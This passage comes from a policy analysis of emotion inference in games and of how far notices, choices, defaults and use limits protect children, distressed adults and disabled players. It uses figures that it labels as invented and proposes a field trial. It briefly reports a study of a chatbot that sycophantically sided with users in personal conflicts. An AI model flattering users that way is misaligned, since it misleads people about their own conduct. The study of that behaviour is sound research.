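The twelve-year-old may never see the pop-up because she plays on her brother's account after he has closed it. She also has few alternatives, because her friends all play this game. The adult in distress can read the message but plays to avoid thinking, and may leave only to spend just as much on another game. The bottom row is the product of the six steps. For the average adult, this is:

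0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.073

The next table shows the share protected if the company or a regulator made one step perfect and left the others alone.

| Step made perfect | Average adult | Twelve-year-old | Adult in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Attention | 12.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Understanding | 9.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Relevance | 18.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
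| Alternative | 14.6% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Taking the alternative, with less harm | 9.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Improving the weakest step would help most. For the average adult, that step is relevance, so it would help to explain that the game uses frustration to time its offers. For the other two players, it is having an alternative, which no wording can provide. Even with a perfect alternative, the pop-up would protect only about one twelve-year-old in 43. To protect half of them, the six steps would need an average probability of about 0.89.

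These estimates of the gains are also optimistic, because players whom the company forced to look at the pop-up would probably care less about it than players who noticed it on their own.

### Players who cannot understand and players who cannot refuse

*Children's Data Lives* (2025), a series of interviews for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes two ten-year-olds with different problems. Margot thought cookies were things people brought into class to share. Arianna explained that one game could pass her personal information to many others, "but I have to in order to play the game". A clearer notice might help Margot, but Arianna already understood the risk and needed a way to play without giving up her information.

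*Generational Differences in Understandings of Privacy Terminology* (Moremen, Hoogsteden and Birrell, 2024) asked people in three age groups to define terms from real privacy policies. None of the 14 children aged 10 and 11 could fully define "privacy policy", compared with 9 of 15 young adults and 3 of 11 residents of a retirement community. Five of the children and four of the retirees thought a privacy policy was a form of protection. People who believe this might also find a pop-up about face recording reassuring. The samples were small, and the participants were probably wealthier than average, so understanding could be worse among other groups.

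However, all 13 children who joined the discussion said they regularly made up personal details when a website asked for them. Two 13-year-olds in the ICO interviews had learned to cut their internet connection to stop advertisements interrupting a game. Children can evidently protect themselves when a nuisance is obvious and the fix is easy. But they cannot see the racing game's estimate of their frustration, and they cannot fake a facial expression as easily as they can make up a birthday.

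Making the notice more fun would mainly help children who cannot understand it. Supercell, the maker of Brawl Stars, has turned its privacy policy into a quiz that rewards players with game coins, but children have to open the policy to find it, and the ICO report could not establish whether it had any effect. Children do not necessarily know what works for other children, either. Moremen and colleagues describe a study in which children aged 7 to 13 designed privacy warnings, and only 37 of the 150 drawings had all three features of an effective warning. Liu et al. (2025), who worked with children on privacy notices, suggest using the notices as "teachable moments". That could make children better at judging later games, but it would not help Arianna.

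Adults in distress may also understand a notice and still be unable to act on it, for instance because the game is the only thing that helps them through the evening. There is little direct evidence about this group.

### Terms, icons and pop-ups

A line in the terms of use would not satisfy the Commission's guidelines, and the NameDrop experiments showed that hardly anyone would read it. If only 1% of players noticed the line, it would protect about one in 800 average adults. A journalist or regulator could still find it, but a company could make that harder with vague wording such as "we analyse gameplay signals".

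An icon could help players who read slowly or speak another language. But unlike the black octagons on Chilean food, a small smiling face in the corner of a racing game does not look like a warning, so players might take it for a fun feature. Players with poor sight could miss it. A company could make the icon ineffective just by designing it to be small and friendly.

A pop-up at launch is harder to miss, but some of the best recent evidence suggests that even a message that stays on the screen can change opinions without changing behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their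 trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but did not detectably reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to apologise.

These results do not rule out a small benefit. The researchers had chosen 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the 95% interval for the strongest warning includes a drop of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot, which may matter most to lonely users.

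The pop-up would also fail to inform some players with disabilities. The European Commission says that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements to those in existing EU law. Many games have menus that screen readers cannot read, so a blind player might never learn that the camera is estimating their mood. The company could reach more people by combining text with speech. But it could also make the pop-up less effective by placing it among four others, each with a bright "Play" button.

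### A notice at the moment of the offer

The company could instead give a just-in-time notice with the offer itself, such as "You seem frustrated, so we are showing you this car." This would make the relevance much clearer. Players would also have no time to forget the notice, and, like the "inferred" message in the art gallery experiment, it might put some of them off buying. For children, the Commission's guidelines recommend showing information when it becomes relevant.

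However, the message would arrive when a frustrated player was least inclined to think about it. It could embarrass a player in distress, and it would puzzle or insult one who was not frustrated. Frequent players would get used to it. The company could also replace the explanation with "picked for you", which would be true and might sell more cars.

### Showing players the inferred emotion

A more ambitious design would display the game's estimate and let the player correct it. *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking* (Ellenberg and Krug, 2025) proposes this for virtual reality. Users could see and correct the system's interpretation of their face, adjust how strongly the system read their expressions, and switch it off. The short workshop paper did not test the design, but related studies show how people might react.

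In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own chat histories. The users were more curious than upset, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. On a scale from 1 to 5, comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, and 4.82 for those they found neither. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

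A right to correct would help with only some of these inferences. In 22 cases people were uncomfortable with an inaccurate inference, and in 15 with an accurate one. People sometimes wanted to restrict who could use an accurate inference instead of changing it. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences (2.58) than with the AI company using them to improve conversations (3.75). In the racing game, a correction could even make things worse, because a player who tells the game that they are angry and not sad can help the company time its next offer better. Corrections would protect players only if the company could not use them to sell.

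#### When the display changes the feeling

Showing people a label for their emotions can also change what they believe they feel. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) tested this with 64 people using skin conductance, an electrical measure that changes with sweating. The researchers told some participants that the signal showed how "alert and engaged" they were, told others that it showed how "stressed" they were, and gave a control group no such label. The labels significantly influenced the emotions people thought they had. Participants had ways to check the system, but some still overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about them.

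People can trust a system that doesn't work. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), users wrote about their feelings while an "E-meter" with random readings appeared to measure their mood. Many users tested it by changing what they wrote, yet the median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and many made excuses for its mistakes. In *The influence of sham feedback on physiological processing during fear-driven stimulation*, Ehlers, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) also found that false signals about the body could influence how people regulated their emotions, though some kinds did so more than others.

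Accurate feedback may also influence how people report their feelings. *In Sync* describes an experiment in which people who saw their heart rate while doing short tasks gave reports of stress that matched it more closely. They may have become better at sensing their own bodies, or they may have copied the display. The feedback did not change stress overall. Even wearing a sensor might affect the emotions people report. In a randomised trial, *The impact of wearing a heart rate monitoring wristband*, museum visitors who wore one reported more pleasant emotions, though the researchers could not yet say why.

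People do not always accept a system's inferences about their emotions. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a study of smartwatches, users trusted themselves when they were certain how they felt. But data suggesting that they were in a worse state sometimes worried them, and a few felt that more positive data had invalidated their negative emotions. Four participants in *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) also noticed that an analysis of their messages did not match their feelings. If certainty protects people, players who are confused about their feelings are probably the most suggestible, and they may include many people in distress. Telling them that they "seem hopeless" would be a dangerous way to comply with a right to information.

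Explaining how the software works might reduce this deference. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) found that explaining a mood-reading algorithm could undermine users' confidence if they already had a theory of how it worked, because they fixated on its flaws, but helped users who had no theory. Springer and Whittaker wanted to build successful systems, so they saw lost confidence as a problem, but it could benefit a player who is about to buy a car because the game has classified them as angry.

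Users would have plenty of flaws to notice. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise seven categories of emotion in people wearing headsets, which hide the upper face. On a measure that counts both missed emotions and false alarms, it scored 41% using video alone and 51% with muscle sensors added. The test covered only two people, who acted out emotions from photographs. An ordinary webcam captures more of the face, but real frustration is often less obvious than acted frustration.

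#### Autistic players and the right to correct

Ellenberg and Krug note that autistic people show facial expressions less often, and that other people tend to judge their expressions as less accurate. Software trained on other people's faces may therefore misread them. Autistic players who saw the misreadings might start to exaggerate their expressions so that the game recognises them. Many autistic people already hide their autistic traits around others. Researchers call this masking and have linked it to exhaustion and a threatened sense of self.

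A game can teach people to perform for its software. Nierula and colleagues describe EmojiHeroVR, a game that plays a tone to reward players when it detects that they have made the expression shown by an emoji. Its designers first trained players to make the expressions, so its data contain expressions that players had learned the system would recognise. For this reason, Ellenberg and Krug want the software to adapt to users and let them switch it off.

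Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that the player's answer should count when the player and the software disagree. People who label the same expression often disagree, and some of that disagreement remains however many people label it. With realistic numbers of labellers, software cannot reliably recover this remaining disagreement for a single case, so a high confidence score does not prove that the software has found the emotion's meaning. Inoshita adds the moral premise that a system should not have the final say on something it cannot recover.

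The argument supports letting the player overrule the game, but it does not show that players always know what they feel. Work by Hollis and colleagues suggests that the display might already have changed their answer. The company could reduce this problem by asking players how they feel before showing them the estimate. But Kassam and Mendes found, in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, that asking people about their feelings changed their bodily reactions to an emotional situation. Frequently asking "Is this right?" could also be an unwelcome interruption for people who play to take their mind off things.

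### A real choice, or no face reading unless the player wants it

With an active choice, the company would show two equally prominent buttons, "Play with face reading" and "Play without face reading". Both would start the same game with the same rewards. If face reading were off by default, the game would read a player's face only if the player turned the feature on in the settings. Experiments with cookie banners and log-in screens, and Apple's tracking prompt, suggest that either design would have a much larger effect than rewording the notice.

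Comparing these designs in the racing game requires more invented figures. Suppose that 60% of average adults, 40% of twelve-year-olds and 50% of adults in distress would choose to play without face reading if the screen reached them. Suppose also that 10% of each group would turn the feature on if it were off by default, and that a reward of free coins would raise that share to 40% of average adults, 80% of twelve-year-olds and 50% of adults in distress. The comparison also assumes that the company respects every choice.

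| Design | Average adult | Twelve-year-old | Adult in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up at launch | 7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Active choice with the same game either way | 57% | 32% | 48% |
| Off by default, no reward for turning it on | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Off by default, free coins for turning it on | 60% | 20% | 50% |

The default does so well because it protects people who notice nothing. But a reward could undo most of its advantage for children, and it is realistic to assume they would take the coins. Many children in the ICO interviews thought sharing personal details for extra lives or game currency was a good deal. The ICO's *Children's Data Lives*, from the first year of the same project, described data as feeling like the only currency children had for getting what they wanted online. Equal service therefore has to include equal rewards, whichever default the company sets.

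Limiting the default to players who say they are children would miss many children. A nine-year-old told the ICO researchers that she gave her age as 13 to get all the games, and her mother said the girl made a new account whenever parental controls were turned on. Another mother raised the age on her daughter's tablet so that she could use an app that paid money. The default would protect these children only if it applied to everyone.

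Active choice would leave out the girl who plays on her brother's account, because his answer would apply to her too. It would also do little for players who press whatever gets them into the game fastest. The children in the study saw "accept" as a step rather than a decision. A company could exploit this by asking again every session until the player gives in, or by making the version without face reading slower to load.

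### Telling a regulator, researchers or parents

The law could also require companies to report their emotion inference to regulators and independent researchers, who have more time and expertise than players. Regulators could compare frustration scores with the offers that followed, and researchers could check whether children or distressed adults spent more after high scores. This would help players who never read disclosures. It would depend on officials acting on the reports, though, and New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests they may not.

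If 90% of players were average adults and 10% were twelve-year-olds, the company could report that its pop-up protected 6.6% of players, although it protected hardly any children. The reports would therefore need separate figures for each group. But the company should not infer distress or autism from players' faces just to report these figures, so some of them would have to come from volunteers.

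Reporting to parents suits young children better than teenagers. A parent could turn off face reading for a seven-year-old who does not know what a camera does. But a report of how a 15-year-old felt each evening would give the parent intimate information the teenager had not chosen to share. Some parents in the ICO study already used cameras, speakers and location trackers to watch their children, and the researchers worried that children might come to see constant monitoring as normal. Telling parents only that the game infers emotions would be much less intrusive. But such a notice would not protect children whose parents are too busy to read it, and a company could bury it in a weekly promotional email.

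### Limits on use, and what they might take away

The case for limits is strongest where players can neither understand nor refuse emotion inference. A rule that games may not use estimates of emotion to time, choose or price offers would protect the girl on her brother's account and the blind player who never heard the pop-up. It would also protect players who are not calm enough to read a disclosure. As with American credit card fees, a limit might achieve far more than a disclosure if regulators could enforce it.

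A ban that covered only face reading would be as easy to evade as a notice duty that exempts call transcripts, because a game can guess that a player is frustrated after five losses in a row without seeing their face.

Opponents of bans can reply that the same technology helps people. Someone might want a watch to track their mood, or a chatbot to recognise a crisis and suggest a helpline. Hollis and colleagues surveyed 188 people, many of whom were strongly interested in tracking their stress and emotions automatically. Ellenberg and Krug describe tools that use emotion recognition to help autistic people interpret other people's faces. Nierula and colleagues hope to use emotion recognition in therapy and to train health workers in communication.

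There is little evidence yet for these benefits. *Exploring the Frontiers of Technology in Forensic Psychiatric Youth Care* cites a review in which most studies found that wearables helped with stress, but there were too few studies to draw conclusions. In a small pilot trial, *Feasibility of using a biofeedback device in mindfulness training*, a device that gave feedback on breathing reduced stress no more than meditation training alone. The limited evidence is a reason to test such products, and a complete ban would make testing harder.

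A limit on selling would still allow most of these uses. A watch could show its owner a mood estimate, and a chatbot could suggest a helpline. Some cases would be harder, such as a wellbeing app that detects low mood, offers a free breathing exercise and then advertises a paid subscription. A rule could allow the exercise but forbid the app from using the mood estimate to time the advertisement. A limit on selling would not solve every problem of compulsion, either. A young person in secure psychiatric care might benefit from a wristband that detects rising anger but be unable to refuse it.

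### A field trial that could settle the main question

The main uncertainty is whether any notice of emotion inference reduces harm to vulnerable users, and how it compares with a choice or a limit. A trial could answer this if a game company let independent researchers randomly assign households to one of five versions of the same game:

- **Minimum notice:** the pop-up at launch.
- **Notice with a reason:** a pop-up that adds that the game uses frustration to time its offers.
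- **Active choice:** two equal buttons, with the same game and rewards.
- **Off by default:** face reading only for players who turn it on, with no reward for doing so.
- **No face reading:** the same game and the same number of offers, but at random times.

Assigning each household to a single version would stop siblings who share an account from seeing different ones. The trial should last at least three months to show whether players get used to the notice. It would need separate groups of average adults, children and adults in distress. The researchers should recruit children through schools, with consent from both parent and child, because the ages on game accounts are unreliable. They could identify distress with a standard questionnaire. Autistic players and people who use screen readers should also take part, even if there are too few of them for precise estimates.

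The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows why the trial should measure more than opinions. Researchers would record whether players knew about the face reading and whether they avoided it. The main outcome would be whether players made a purchase they regretted a week later. Players would also report distress and any effort to control their faces. To keep the trial safe, the company should refund all purchases at the end, and children's offers should be priced in game coins instead of money. The researchers should stop any version that clearly increases players' distress.

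The version without face reading shows how much of the harm a design could remove. Let H be the share of players who regret a purchase. Then:

Share of avoidable harm removed = (H with minimum notice − H with the design) / (H with minimum notice − H with no face reading)

Suppose 10% of players regret a purchase with the minimum notice, 7% with the active choice and 6% with no face reading. The active choice then removes 3 of the 4 percentage points of regret that face reading adds, or 75%. If regret were just as common without face reading, emotion-based timing would not be causing it, and no disclosure about that timing could help.

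EU law rules out a version that reads faces without telling players, so the trial could not directly measure how much regret the minimum notice prevents. It could still compare how many players leave the version with the notice and how many leave a version with neither face reading nor a notice. The difference would roughly measure how many people the notice drives away, but not how many it protects.

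The trial would need about 3,200 players per version in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in regretted purchases from 10% to 8%. With five versions and three groups, that is 48,000 players. Detecting the effect of a very weak notice would take many more. If 5% of children left the game without the pop-up and 5.5% left with it, researchers would need about 31,000 children per version. Only a large company has that many players, but a smaller trial could still rule out a large effect.

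Showing players their inferred emotions could upset them, so this should first be tested in its own smaller trial. Researchers could ask players how they felt, show half of them the software's estimate, and then ask everyone again. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of seeing the estimate from the effect of being asked. If distressed players' answers moved towards the estimate more than other players' answers did, the company should not show the estimate to distressed players by default.
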